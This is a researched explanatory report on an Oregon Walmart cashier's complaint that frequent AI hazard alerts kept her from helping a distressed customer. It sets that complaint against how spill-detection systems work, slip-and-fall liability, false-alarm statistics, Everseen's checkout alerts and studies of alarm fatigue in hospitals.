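# An Oregon Walmart cashier's complaint about AI safety alerts, November 2026

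## What the cashier reported and how well it is documented

In November 2026 a Walmart cashier in Oregon complained that AI-generated safety alerts kept interrupting her work. She said she got up to 15 in a shift, and that they kept her from helping a crying customer who needed a pregnancy test. Searches have found only one news report of the episode, *Walmart Cashier Says AI Safety Alerts Stopped Her From Helping* by Terence Repelente, published by International Business Times UK on 27 November 2026. They found no second witness and no reply from Walmart, so the cashier's account is the only known evidence.

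In this case, an AI safety alert is a notice that software generates and sends to a worker about a possible hazard in the store, such as a wet floor. The term is unrelated to "AI safety" in the more common sense of trying to keep AI systems from doing harm.

### Walmart, the front end and the work phone

Walmart is the largest employer in the United States. It has 2.1 million workers (Burleigh, 2026, *Walmart has a message for its 2.1 million workers*), whom it calls associates.

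A cashier works at the front end, the checkout area near the doors. She scans goods, takes payment, and tells customers where things are, since she is often the first employee they find. Some front-end staff oversee the self-checkout machines instead of running a register.

Those self-checkout hosts were getting alerts from an AI camera system years before the Oregon complaint. HuffPost's *Self-Checkout Headaches May Be Putting Walmart Workers Too Close To Shoppers* (2020) describes an anti-theft system from Everseen, an Irish company, that uses cameras to follow customers' movements and work out whether someone has bagged an item without scanning it. The system then alerts the host, who helps the customer scan whatever they missed. IBTimes UK reported that the Oregon cashier's complaint concerns safety alerts, and nothing found so far connects it with Everseen.

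Retail Brew's *Key takeaways from Walmart Associates Week* reports that around 1.3 million US associates carry devices that suggest what to do next, show the store layout and help them find products. Walmart (2025) had announced a year earlier that it would bring new AI tools to store associates through its associate app, to make work more efficient and remove "friction". This doesn't confirm the alerts that the cashier described, but it makes them plausible, because Walmart already uses software to direct associates through the devices they carry. If her alerts arrive on the same device, they interrupt her on a tool she could use to find a pregnancy test for a customer.

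### The episode

According to the article's headline and summary, the cashier said that a customer in tears needed a pregnancy test, and that the cashier wanted to help but the safety alerts interfered.

It is not clear whether an alert pulled her away from a customer she was already serving, or whether she was already dealing with an alert when the customer came looking for help. It is also unclear what help the customer needed. Telling someone which aisle to go to takes a few seconds, but walking there with them or finding a colleague to unlock a display case takes much longer and is easier to interrupt.

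The largest gap is what she had to do when she received an alert. Dismissing one with a tap would take a moment, but looking for a spill in another part of the store would take her off the front end for minutes, and a customer at the register would have to wait or find someone else. Her complaint fits either kind of alert, though the second would explain the delay more easily. The type of hazard also matters, because a blocked fire exit is a much better reason to leave a customer than a misplaced cart.

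IBTimes UK wrote in its headline that the alerts "stopped" the cashier from helping, which suggests that the customer never got her help. In its summary, it wrote that they "delayed assistance to a distressed customer", which implies that help came late, from either the cashier or someone else. Together, the two versions support only the claim that the cashier could not help at once, and the headline is not enough to establish that the customer left without a test.

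"Up to 15" is the most alerts she gets in a shift, and her usual number may be much lower. Spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, 15 alerts would come about once every 32 minutes, but hazards are unlikely to occur so regularly, and several alerts in a busy hour would disrupt her more than evenly spaced ones. It is also unclear whether the system sends all of these alerts to her alone or to everyone on duty nearby, in which case a colleague might have been free to respond.

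### Whose claims these are

IBTimes UK attributes two claims directly to the cashier, the number of alerts and the effect on the customer, and paraphrases both. In the outlet's own framing, the case renews "concerns about automation and worker oversight". The outlet also writes in a photo caption that Walmart "reportedly" uses AI to send safety alerts to employees' work phones, which leaves open whether it had any source for the system besides the cashier. According to the caption, the store pictured is not hers.

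The headline, summary and caption do not identify the cashier, her store, the date of the incident or the product behind the alerts. Without these details, an outsider cannot ask a manager or colleague what happened, or look up how the system is supposed to work and whether cashiers are supposed to receive its alerts.

The article's subheading adds that labour advocates are calling for greater human oversight, meaning that workers should have real power to check, delay or overrule a system's instructions without being punished for doing so. It names no advocate or organisation, and it does not show whether they were responding to this cashier or making a general demand. The general demand does exist. Three days later, PYMNTS's *Retail AI Becomes a Bargaining Issue as it Reshapes Store Work* (2026) reported that AI is changing how retailers hire, schedule, monitor and discipline staff. That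 report provides useful context for the complaint but does not corroborate it.

### An earlier complaint about false alerts

Walmart workers may have reported the same problem that summer. *Walmart Employees Tasked with Correcting AI Errors and Inefficient Workflows*, a machine-written Daily News summary that was online by 18 August 2026, includes "constant false safety alerts" (alerts raised when no hazard needs action) among several complaints by Walmart workers about software. The summary does not name a worker, state or store, and its reference list is empty. Searches did not find the report it drew on.

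The August summary could describe the Oregon cashier, another worker with the same system, or a different system. It is also about alerts that were wrong, whereas the cashier reportedly objected that alerts came often and at a bad moment. That objection could be true even if every alert pointed to a real hazard.

The August summary may not be a second, independent account. The date of the cashier's experience is unknown, so the summary and the November article may both be based on a single earlier interview. If they are not, at least two workers have complained about safety alerts at Walmart, which makes the cashier's story more credible. Only the missing original report could show whether the two share a source.

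The August summary also contains the closest thing to a company position, a statement attributed to Walmart's vice president of associate technology that the company will not penalise employees for bypassing AI instructions. The summary appeared three months before the November article, so the statement cannot be a reply to it. If the statement is accurate and covers safety alerts, the cashier could have left an alert unanswered and served the customer first without penalty, though she may not have known or believed this.

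## How a store camera becomes an alert on a worker's phone

Searches found no public description of the system that sends the Oregon cashier her alerts. Several companies sell products that turn camera footage into hazard alerts, and Walmart holds a patent on a spill detector. These systems all work in roughly the same way. A camera or another sensor records part of the store, and software scores the strength of any signs of a hazard. If the score is high enough, the system notifies a worker, who goes to look and then records what she did. Judging by these systems, the cashier's alerts probably reach her in a similar way.

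### Detecting a possible hazard

icetana AI, a company with no known connection to Walmart, sells software that uses a building's existing security cameras to look for spills, wet patches, dropped items and loose cables. The company advertises continuous monitoring, but the software checks each camera about once a minute, so a new spill can lie on the floor for up to a minute before the software has a chance to find it. A camera also records only what is in view. If a pallet or a line of shoppers hides the puddle, no alert goes out and the hazard stays where it is.

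Other systems use moving cameras. In 2019 the supermarket chain Stop & Shop had robots patrolling its aisles with eight cameras each, some pointed at the floor, according to Claims Journal's *Grocery Stores Improve Safety by Employing Robots to Detect Spills* (2019). A robot can see a spill up close, but only once it reaches the right aisle.

Walmart's patent, *Systems, devices, and methods for detecting spills* (Lewis, Biermann and Charles, 2019), describes a way to detect spills without a camera, using metal electrodes set into the floor. No current flows between the electrodes when the floor is dry, but liquid that covers two of them completes a circuit. The electrical resistance then drops, and the system treats the drop as a spill. It works out the spill's location and size from the position and number of wet electrodes. The resistance also helps to identify the liquid, because water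 gives a different reading from oil or detergent. To narrow the search, the software can start with the products that the store keeps in that area.

Camera systems rely on computer vision, which is software that labels what an image shows, such as "liquid on floor". The label may be wrong if, for example, a reflection looks like a puddle. icetana AI says its software has to distinguish hazards from reflections, shadows, variations in floor tiles and ordinary fixtures such as planters.

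A correct label can also be of little use when the object is something few people would leave a customer to pick up. Claims Journal reported that a robot at a Stop & Shop in Massachusetts alerted staff to a fallen price tag in one aisle and a tiny sprig of herbs in another.

The system also needs a confidence score, a number that shows how strongly the images support the label. *Systems and methods for automatic detection of spills* (Fisher, Black and colleagues, 2021), a patent that belongs to the robotics company Brain Corporation, describes a robot that detects spills. A related patent, listed in RPX's *Systems and methods for automatic detection of spills*, includes a simple way to calculate the score by comparing the number of images in which the software identified the item with the number the robot captured over a set period.

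Suppose the robot takes 20 images of an aisle and the software finds a spill in 18 of them. The score is 18/20, or 0.9. A reflection that looks like a spill in only three images scores 3/20, or 0.15. If the system sends an alert at scores of 0.8 or more, only the spill triggers one.

This method suits a robot because reflections shift as the robot moves. It would help less with a fixed camera. A patch of glare that looks like a puddle at 2:00 will probably still look like one at 2:01, so extra images could raise the score of a false detection. IPIQ's *Real-Time Robot-Mounted Spill Detection System with Multi-Cameras Utilizing Deep Learning*, a patent application from January 2026, describes another method, in which several neural networks (programs that learn from examples) analyze the images separately and the system combines their results by vote. Voting should remove errors that only one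 network makes, but it will not remove an error they all share, which could happen if none of them was trained on images of a floor like the store's.

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but also interrupts workers with more false alerts. Lewis and colleagues suggest a threshold that filters out footsteps and the traces of water people carry in on their shoes. Without one, their floor could produce an alert for nearly every customer who walked in on a rainy day.

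### Getting the alert to a worker

Alerts from icetana AI's software can go to a cleaning team, a safety officer or a cleaning robot. Dragonfruit AI's *Liquid Spill Detection* describes a similar product that lets stores choose zones, rules and "response routing", so alerts from different parts of a store can go to different people. In Walmart's patent, the system sends the notice to the mobile device of the person assigned to clean up the spill. It can also rank the tasks, and would put spilled detergent ahead of spilled orange juice because detergent is the greater health hazard.

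None of these documents mentions cashiers receiving alerts. If the Oregon cashier's alerts are about floor hazards, her store may have made responding to them part of her job, or the system may send them to everyone nearby.

Either arrangement can interrupt a worker who is busy with a customer. A system could hold back alerts while a cashier has a sale open at the register, but an alert could still interrupt a cashier helping someone who hasn't started a sale, such as a customer who walks up in tears to ask for a pregnancy test.

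The details in an alert can affect how long it interrupts a worker. Tiwari and Bogolea (2019), in a patent application from Simbe Robotics, a maker of store robots, describe an alert that gives the location of the hazard and advice on how to clean it up. With that information, a worker can judge whether the hazard can wait and bring the right equipment, without first having to go and look. Alerts can also arrive after a colleague has already mopped the floor, or arrive twice for one spill if the software treats each new image as a new hazard.

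The worker then checks the spot in person, which takes her away from her other work. She has to do this even if nothing is there, unless she can rule out the hazard from where she is standing. In its August summary, Daily News mentions false safety alerts at Walmart that "require human context to resolve", which suggests that workers have to sort out the software's mistakes themselves.

After the check, someone has to close the alert. The Stop & Shop robot went back to each piece of debris and waited until an employee pressed a button to confirm that it was gone. In the system described by Lewis and colleagues, a person also confirms that the task is complete and then resets the system. In both cases the worker's response means "cleaned". A worker who finds a dry floor needs a separate way to report that. Otherwise the system will count the false alert as a hazard she dealt with, and the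 store will have no record of how often its software was wrong.

If nobody responds, a system can repeat the alert, pass it to a colleague or tell a manager. Repeated alerts add to the interruptions, and an alert sent to a whole group may get no response because everyone assumes someone else is on the way. Dragonfruit AI offers a central dashboard with alert tracking and performance reports, so managers at head office could see how a store handles its alerts. If an unanswered alert moves to a colleague after two minutes, the Oregon cashier can finish helping her customer and little is lost, but if it goes to her manager as a missed task, she has a reason to leave the customer. Nothing published shows which happens at Walmart.

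### What Walmart's own systems look for

Walmart was interested in finding spills with cameras at least seven years before the Oregon complaint. Walmart (2019) described its Intelligent Retail Lab, a working grocery store of 50,000 square feet fitted with sensors, cameras and processors to gather information about what was happening inside. Chain Store Age's *Four ways Walmart's IRL store puts a new spin on immersive retail* lists "tending to spills on the sales floor" among the uses of the lab's cameras. But the lab's team had more than 200 ideas to test and began with the meat shelves, where sensors and cameras tracked how much stock was left. Walmart may have later tested spill detection there and introduced it elsewhere, but no source found so far shows that it did.

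The electrode patent, also from 2019, is similarly weak evidence. It shows that Walmart thought the idea was worth protecting, but companies patent many things they never build.

There is better evidence that Walmart sends software alerts to workers' phones. Walmart's *Retail, Rewired* (2025) describes how Troy, a technician at a store in Kentucky, got an alert on his phone that a refrigerated case was likely to fail. The alert came from a "digital twin", a virtual model of the store that updates in real time. The twin predicted the failure up to two weeks ahead, created a work order and sent it to Troy with a visual model showing the case's wiring and the parts he would need.

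This is the most complete in-store alert chain Walmart has described, and it avoids most of the problems the Oregon cashier reported. Troy's job is to fix refrigerators, and with two weeks' notice he could choose when to do it. A spill alert can't come two weeks ahead, but it could still go to someone whose job is to clean floors.

The same Walmart page has a glossary of 12 tools, none of which detects spills or other floor hazards. Walmart says these are only a few of the thousands it uses, so the omission doesn't prove much. Reporters who toured Walmart and Sam's Club stores in June 2026 did not describe any hazard alerts either. Retail Brew's *Four pieces of technology Walmart is using to keep stores in shape* describes a computer vision tool, then in about 30% of Walmart stores, that recognises fruit and vegetables at the register. It also describes a Sam's Club robot that scrubs floors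 while counting clothes by reading their radio tags, but it doesn't mention the robot detecting spills.

Walmart does use cameras to alert checkout staff, but the alerts are about theft and scanning errors. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, Walmart had computer vision for this purpose in more than 1,000 stores, at both staffed registers and self-checkouts. Workers have complained of false alerts from this kind of system too.

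A Walmart spokeswoman described the technology as an investment "to ensure the safety of our customers and associates". If Walmart uses "safety" this broadly, the Oregon cashier's "safety alerts" might be about theft, or something else that managers class as a safety matter, rather than wet floors. This is speculation, but it's a reason not to assume that every alert pointed to a physical danger.

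Walmart has also tried safety devices that workers wear. *Safety Wearables Help Keep Associates Safe at Work* (Johnson, 2021) describes a programme that began about three years earlier at a grocery distribution centre in Virginia. The article is about warehouse workers, so little of it applies to cashiers.

Walmart has confirmed that it sends maintenance alerts to a technician's phone and uses cameras to alert staff at checkouts. The evidence that it sends hazard alerts to cashiers comes from the Oregon worker's account, the IBTimes UK caption about alerts to "work phones", and perhaps the August summary. Public sources don't show which hazards those alerts cover or whether cameras produce them.

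### Why stores and workers want alerts

The sooner someone finds a wet floor, the fewer people risk being injured on it. icetana AI claims that a floor hazard goes unnoticed for 20 to 30 minutes on average without its software, and for about a minute with it. The company sells the software and gives no source for the average. Even so, a camera that checks the floor every minute will often detect a spill before an employee walks past.

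Walmart has particular reason to care about injuries. IPJC (2026), a document for the company's investors, reports that Walmart had the second-highest number of severe workplace injuries among US employers between 2015 and 2022. This is a count, not a rate, so Walmart's size explains at least part of it, and it covers every kind of severe injury. The document also cites a journalist who found 244 reports of alleged hazards at Walmart sites since January 2023 in the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. These included freezer accidents, gun violence and exposure to carbon monoxide, and a camera that detects puddles would have prevented few of them.

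OSHA's federal rule on walking and working surfaces also requires employers to keep workplace floors clean and, as far as feasible, dry. Employers must inspect floors regularly and correct any hazard before employees use the surface again, or block it off until they can fix it. The rule protects employees and lets employers choose how to find hazards, so a store can comply with regular patrols and no AI. Oregon enforces its own workplace safety rules through a state agency, and those rules must be at least as effective as the federal ones.

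*Slip risks on a supermarket's smooth floor*, a case study from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, shows how a store can handle spills without cameras. It gives three priorities: find the spill without delay, clean it up quickly and thoroughly, and keep people away until the floor is dry. The store had enough staff on the floor to notice spills, trained all of them in what to do, and put cleaning equipment at several "spill stations". Cameras could help with the first priority, but workers would still have to do the other two. If a store has fewer people on the floor because it has alerts, it will find spills faster but may take longer to clean them up.

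Some Walmart workers have complained of too few alerts. In an undated account published by the workers' group United for Respect, a Walmart cashier named Mriana describes a medical emergency involving a cashier three registers away. A customer had to get help, and the sick cashier left in an ambulance. Mriana says staff no longer had the handheld devices that alerted them when a cashier called for assistance or reported an accident, so someone had to walk to the service desk.

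A working alert system could have brought help to that register within seconds. Mriana wanted cashiers to be able to send alerts, while the Oregon cashier objected to the ones she received. These complaints are compatible, and one phone could handle both kinds of message. A call for help from someone who can see the emergency is also much less likely to be a mistake than a camera's label. In Mass Market Retailers' *Walmart tests body cameras for store employees amid safety concerns*, a critic of the body cameras similarly demands "safe staffing and panic buttons".

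Many retail workers feel they need such protection. Fortune's *Nearly half of retail workers say they were abused by customers* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 35% of retail workers reported feeling unsafe on the job, up from 27% the year before. A security equipment company with an interest in the result helped commission the poll. In a retail union's survey of its members, 57% reported verbal harassment or intimidation from a customer, coworker or manager in the previous year. These figures make a stronger case for a button that calls for help than for automatic notices about the floor.

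### How an alert becomes evidence against the store

In many US states, a shopper who slips and sues the store must show that the store knew about the hazard ("actual notice") or should have known about it ("constructive notice"). Constructive notice usually means that the hazard had been there so long that a careful store would have found it.

Time often decides these cases. *Inspecting Floors Every 15 Minutes May Defeat a “Constructive Notice” Argument*, an article by the US law firm Dinsmore, describes a Florida lawsuit in which Walmart cited numerous earlier rulings that 15 minutes or less is too short for constructive notice. The court thought the closest match was a 2021 case in which security footage showed that an employee had inspected the area ten minutes before the shopper fell. So cameras already help stores defend themselves, even when no software analyses the footage.

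An automatic alert could weaken that defence. Suppose a bottle breaks at 2:00, the system sends an alert at 2:01, and a shopper slips at 2:10. Without the alert, a Florida store could argue that ten minutes was not long enough to find the spill. With it, the shopper's lawyer can cite the exact times in the system's log and argue that the store had actual notice for nine minutes and did nothing. If the store replied that no employee had read the alert, a court would have to decide whether an unread alert on a worker's phone counts as the store's knowledge.

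Shoppers were making a version of this argument before such software was common. In a case that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled on in 2018, a man who had slipped on a spill argued that the store had actual notice, partly because a surveillance camera covered the area and "may have been actively monitored" at the time. He had to guess whether anyone was watching, but where software checks the footage and logs what it finds, a shopper's lawyer could ask for the log. The Florida and Louisiana cases don't bind Oregon's courts, though the distinction between actual and constructive notice is common in American law.

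Companies that sell hazard detection present the log as protection for the store. icetana AI records the time of every event and promises "a complete audit trail if a claim ever arises", and Dragonfruit AI says its product makes slip-and-fall cases easier to defend. The log does help the store if workers answer quickly, because an alert at 2:01 and a clean floor at 2:04 are good evidence that the store was careful. An alert still open at 2:10 would support the shopper's claim.

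A store with such a log has a legal reason to want workers to answer every alert, including those that are probably false. An unanswered false alert looks the same in the log as an unanswered real one, and unless the store has kept the footage, it may be unable to show later that the floor was dry. Checking an alert takes a worker a few minutes, but an unchecked spill could lead to a lawsuit. The log is unlikely to show the delay to a customer at the register.

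No available document shows that Walmart keeps a log of this kind for the Oregon cashier's alerts, or that legal risk affects how her managers want her to respond. If Walmart does keep one, the reported promise not to penalise workers who bypass AI instructions would remove only part of the pressure on her. She might not be disciplined for helping the customer first, but if someone fell, there would still be a record of the unanswered alert.

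## Why many alerts can be false and how workers learn to ignore them

Software that is almost always right can still send mostly false alerts, because hazards are rare. When a camera watches a floor that is usually clean, the software has thousands of chances a day to raise a false alert and only a few to raise a true one. Workers who keep walking over to find a dry floor may learn to respond late or not at all. Researchers have studied that reaction mostly in hospitals.

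### How rare hazards lead to false alerts

The detection rate, which technical papers usually call recall or sensitivity, is the share of real hazards that trigger an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that trigger one. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real hazard. Precision matters most to the worker, because she sees the alerts but not the thousands of clean floors that the software correctly ignored.

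Precision depends on both rates and on how common hazards are. If d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and h is the share of checks in which a hazard is in view, then:

precision = (d × h) ÷ (d × h + f × (1 − h))

The top line is the share of all checks that produce a true alert. The bottom line adds the share that produce a false one. When h is tiny, even a very small f can result in more false alerts than true ones.

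This example uses invented figures, not data from Walmart or any other store. Suppose software checks 50 camera views once a minute for eight hours, which makes 24,000 checks, and 10 of those checks show a real hazard. If the software detects 90% of the hazards, it raises 9 true alerts. A false-alarm rate of only 0.1% on the other 23,990 checks adds about 24 false alerts. Only 9 of the 33 alerts, or about 27%, are true.

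If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the software still detects 90% of hazards, it produces about 2 false alerts and its precision rises to about 79%. If a worker got 15 alerts in a shift, about 12 would then be for real hazards, compared with about 4 at 27% precision.

The same software has lower precision in a cleaner store. If a hazard is present in only 5 of the 24,000 checks, the software still produces about 24 false alerts but only 4 or 5 true ones, and precision falls to about 16%.

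A store usually can't get from 27% to 79% just by raising the threshold for an alert, because some real hazards also have low scores. A thin film of clear water might score lower than a bright reflection, so a threshold that screens out the reflection would also miss the water. Suppose the higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but also cuts the detection rate to 70%. The table compares this with the other two cases.

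| Invented case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hazardous checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | about 24 | about 27% | 1 |
| Better software | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | about 2 | about 79% | 1 |
| Original software, higher threshold | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | about 2 | about 74% | 3 |

The higher threshold spares workers about 22 false alerts, but the software misses hazards in two more checks. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the missed hazards are, since spilled cooking oil is more dangerous than a fallen price tag, and on whether someone would have noticed them anyway.

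These are counts of checks rather than spills. One puddle that stays in view for ten minutes could account for all 10 hazardous checks, and one patch of glare could account for all 24 false alerts. In that case, software that grouped repeated detections would send two alerts, one true and one false. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless the supplier also explains what it counts as one alert.

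### Error rates that researchers have measured

There are no public figures for the precision of Walmart's safety alerts. Searches also found no 2025 or 2026 study that measured floor-hazard alerts in a working store. The closest recent studies are about shoplifting, another rare event that software has to pick out from a lot of ordinary activity.

An older study, *Hazard Detection in Supermarkets using Deep Learning on the Edge* (Murshed, Verenich and colleagues, 2020), did test software on supermarket floors. Its small neural network could run on cheap devices inside a store. The researchers had only 1,180 real photographs, so they made 300 more by pasting pictures of spills and broken eggs onto clean floors, then another 5,020 by flipping, shifting and brightening images. The network was right on about 92% of 1,000 test images.

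Half of those test images showed a hazard, a far higher share than on a real floor. The researchers reported only overall accuracy, without separating missed hazards from false alarms. If the network made both errors equally often, it would detect 92% of hazards and raise a false alarm on 8% of safe images. On the test set, 92% of its alerts would be true. In the invented store above, it would raise about 9 true alerts and 1,900 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 200 would be true. No store would accept that, and commercial products in 2026 are presumably much better. But a store can learn almost nothing from an advertised "92% accuracy" about how often its workers will respond to an alert and find a dry floor.

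A recent shoplifting study has the same problem. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) tested a general-purpose vision model without training it on examples of theft. The model had a precision of 89.5%, a specificity of 92.8% and a recall of 59.3%. The paper presents the high precision as a sign that staff can trust the alerts.

Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the test clips showed a theft. If only 10 clips in 10,000 did and the error rates stayed the same, the model would catch about 6 thefts and flag about 720 innocent shoppers, so precision would be below 1%. In a real store, the system would first use a simpler filter to pick out suspicious moments, so more than 10 in 10,000 of the clips reaching the model would show a theft. How much this helps depends on the filter, and the 89.5% figure does not measure that effect.

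The test itself may also partly explain the low recall. The model saw five evenly spaced frames from each clip, and sometimes the shopper hid the item between two of them. The researchers expect it to catch more thefts in live use, where the frames would centre on the suspicious moment.

*From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) used footage from a working US store. The researchers reduced each shopper to a moving stick figure and trained software to recognise normal movement, so that it could flag anything unusual. They tested it on 898 thefts staged by researchers in the store and 53 real ones from two years of security footage.

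The team scored the software on how reliably it ranked frames of theft above frames of normal shopping, where 100 means always and 50 is no better than guessing. The best model scored 88 on the staged thefts but only 61 on the real ones. Training it on almost 20 million frames of normal shopping from the same store raised its score on real thefts only to 63.

The researchers attribute the gap to changes in cameras, layout and shoppers' behaviour. They staged the thefts in the same store, so another likely reason is that people pretending to steal are easier to spot than people trying not to be seen. The gap may be smaller for floor hazards, since nobody is trying to conceal a spill. Still, a salesperson who pours water on a floor to demonstrate a detector is also staging a test, and may well choose a spot with good light and a clear view.

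Yao and colleagues also compared ways to choose the threshold. A common method balances precision against recall, but it doesn't directly account for how many harmless scenes trigger an alert. Because the team worried that too many alerts could overwhelm store staff, they tried a method that also counts specificity, the share of harmless scenes that trigger no alert. It did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. They also tried recalculating the threshold every time they retrained the software. This improved the scores by 1 to 2%, but the false-alarm rate varied considerably from one period to the next. A worker could have a quiet morning and then an afternoon of false alerts, even if nothing in the store had changed.

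### The Everseen complaints at Walmart

The best-documented complaints about false alerts at Walmart concern Everseen's anti-theft cameras at self-checkout. Walmart began using them in 2017 and had them in more than 2,000 stores by February 2020. Some of the strongest critics worked at Walmart's Arkansas headquarters, which employees call the Home Office. Creative Collaboration's *Walmart employees are out to show its anti-shoplifting AI doesn’t work* (2020), a repost of a Wired magazine story, reports that a group calling itself the Concerned Home Office Associates emailed a journalist in January 2020 and said they were "past their breaking point" with Everseen.

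They also sent a video. According to Fox Business' *Walmart says employee complaints about AI technology are a non-issue*, it appeared to show the system failing to notice when a customer scanned two identical items at once, in a mock theft of goods worth $100. The employees also complained that the system flagged innocent behaviour as theft and caused long lines. One of them called it "a noisy tech, a fake AI that just pretends to safeguard".

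A video made by critics can prove that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The internal emails that HuffPost reviewed are better evidence on false alerts, because corporate employees were discussing the problem among themselves. They wrote that the system treated properly scanned items as unscanned and sent workers to intervene for no reason. During the coronavirus pandemic, each false alert also brought a worker close to a customer, and the employees wondered whether Walmart should switch the system off. An anonymous employee said the false alerts were "no longer just an annoyance" but a health issue.

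If the employees were right about both kinds of mistake, changing the threshold could have reduced one only at the expense of the other.

Walmart rejected the criticism. Its spokesman Scott Pope told Fox Business that the company regularly assessed its technology, had recently improved this system and was confident that it met Walmart's standards. He said workers could ask customers to step back while they fixed a problem at the register. Walmart also told HuffPost that it had found no problem in the data it had evaluated, and that hosts approach customers for many other reasons, such as a coupon or card that doesn't work. Neither report includes an error rate, and Everseen would not say whether it knew how often its system made mistakes. Even if Walmart was right that the system was better than the alternatives, many alerts could still have been false, as its employees said.

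The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, has an entry titled *Walmart's Bagging-Detection False Positives Exposed Workers to Health Risk*. The entry is based only on the HuffPost article, so it does not corroborate the complaints.

Walmart and Everseen later faced each other in a lawsuit. In December 2021 Everseen announced that they had settled it on confidential terms. The announcement includes praise for the technology but no information about its accuracy.

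Shoppers have described similar false alerts at Walmart since then. In The Daily Dot's *And we thought Big Brother was going to be the government*, a man says he was at the checkout with a tub of dip in each hand. He scanned the first and moved it to the bag, and the screen called for an associate. When she arrived, it played a video of him under the words "Possible Item Theft". Several commenters said the same thing had happened to them when they held more than one item. The article is undated but refers to a report from November 2023, and it does not identify whose software the store used. The comments don't show how often this happens, because people who have had trouble are more likely to comment.

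Everseen is still winning customers, including the British supermarket chain Morrisons, which agreed in August 2026 to install its system in 200 stores. When the software detects a possible missed scan, it shows a message on the checkout screen, and shoppers can correct routine mistakes themselves, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Morrisons deploying Everseen AI in 200 UK stores* (2026). Everseen (2026) says the prompts keep lines moving, but its announcement includes no figures for how many are false. If shoppers can dismiss false prompts themselves, the same error rate would interrupt workers less often. This would be harder to arrange for spill alerts, since a store can't expect customers to check the floor.

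### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false or unimportant ones. Hospitals are a good place to study it because their monitors can store every alarm along with the patient's readings, so experts can check later whether anything was wrong.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 31 days in five San Francisco intensive care units, which had 77 beds and treated 461 adults in that time. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

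Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms. They compared each one with the patient's heart tracing, blood pressure and medical record, and judged 88.8% of them false. Many true alarms needed no action either. Of the 168 confirmed alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes that ended too soon to need treatment. Similarly, a store alert about a fallen price tag can be correct but need no action.

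A patient brushing their teeth could set off a hospital alarm, much as a reflection can look like a puddle to a store camera. Staff often had not adjusted the alarm settings to the patient. Many alarms are also very short. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues recommended that hospitals be able to set a delay before some alarms go off. In a store, a delay would prevent alerts about a basket that someone puts down for a moment, but not alerts about glare that lasts all afternoon.

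*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that medical alarm manufacturers accept many false alarms on purpose. Missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than disturbing a nurse. Companies that sell spill detectors have a similar motive to accept false alarms, because they promise stores protection against lawsuits over falls.

Christopher Bonafide of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and his colleagues filmed nurses at work to measure how they responded to alarms, which the San Francisco team had not done. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that they analysed about 5,000 alarms and 210 hours of video. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms were valid, meaning they correctly reported the patient's condition, but only 13% required action. On an ordinary ward, 41% were valid and 1% required action. Nurses exposed to more than 80 unnecessary alarms in the previous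 two hours took over twice as long to respond as those exposed to 29 or fewer.

Bonafide thought alarm fatigue was the most likely explanation. But monitors might also go off more often when patients are sicker and nurses are busier, so the nurses might have been slow because they had more to do. Laboratory experiments can rule this out, because researchers can control how many alarms are false and keep the rest of the work the same. The published paper, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to answer them more slowly, when many were false. Together, the experiments and the videos are good evidence that false alarms slow people down. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that nobody has established the size of the effect and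 that researchers don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue.

A larger video study by Bonafide's group followed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. Over 551 hours, the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, and only 50 of them, about 1 in 235, called for action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. The statistically adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the nurses still responded in 1.2 minutes when an alarm signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. The researchers concluded that nurses were probably using rules of thumb to decide which alarms might be life-threatening. This is sensible when so few alarms matter. Answering an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm a quick response would prevent, outweighs the harm of leaving other work. Someone who weighs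 alarms like this will answer fewer of them as precision falls, even if she is alert and conscientious. But this leads her to skip a real emergency when it looks just like the false alarms she has learned to ignore.

Tiredness probably matters as well. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that increase compounds, a nurse who took 5 minutes to respond in her first hour would take about 13 minutes in her eighth.

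Ignoring alarms can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Nurses say they ignore alarms. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 86.9% said alarms interfered with their ability to work. Nurses also reported paying less attention to alarms during visiting hours, when they had visitors to deal with. A cashier has customers to deal with for most of her shift. These figures come largely from questionnaires, and the reviewers included studies regardless of quality,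 so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the response times measured on video.

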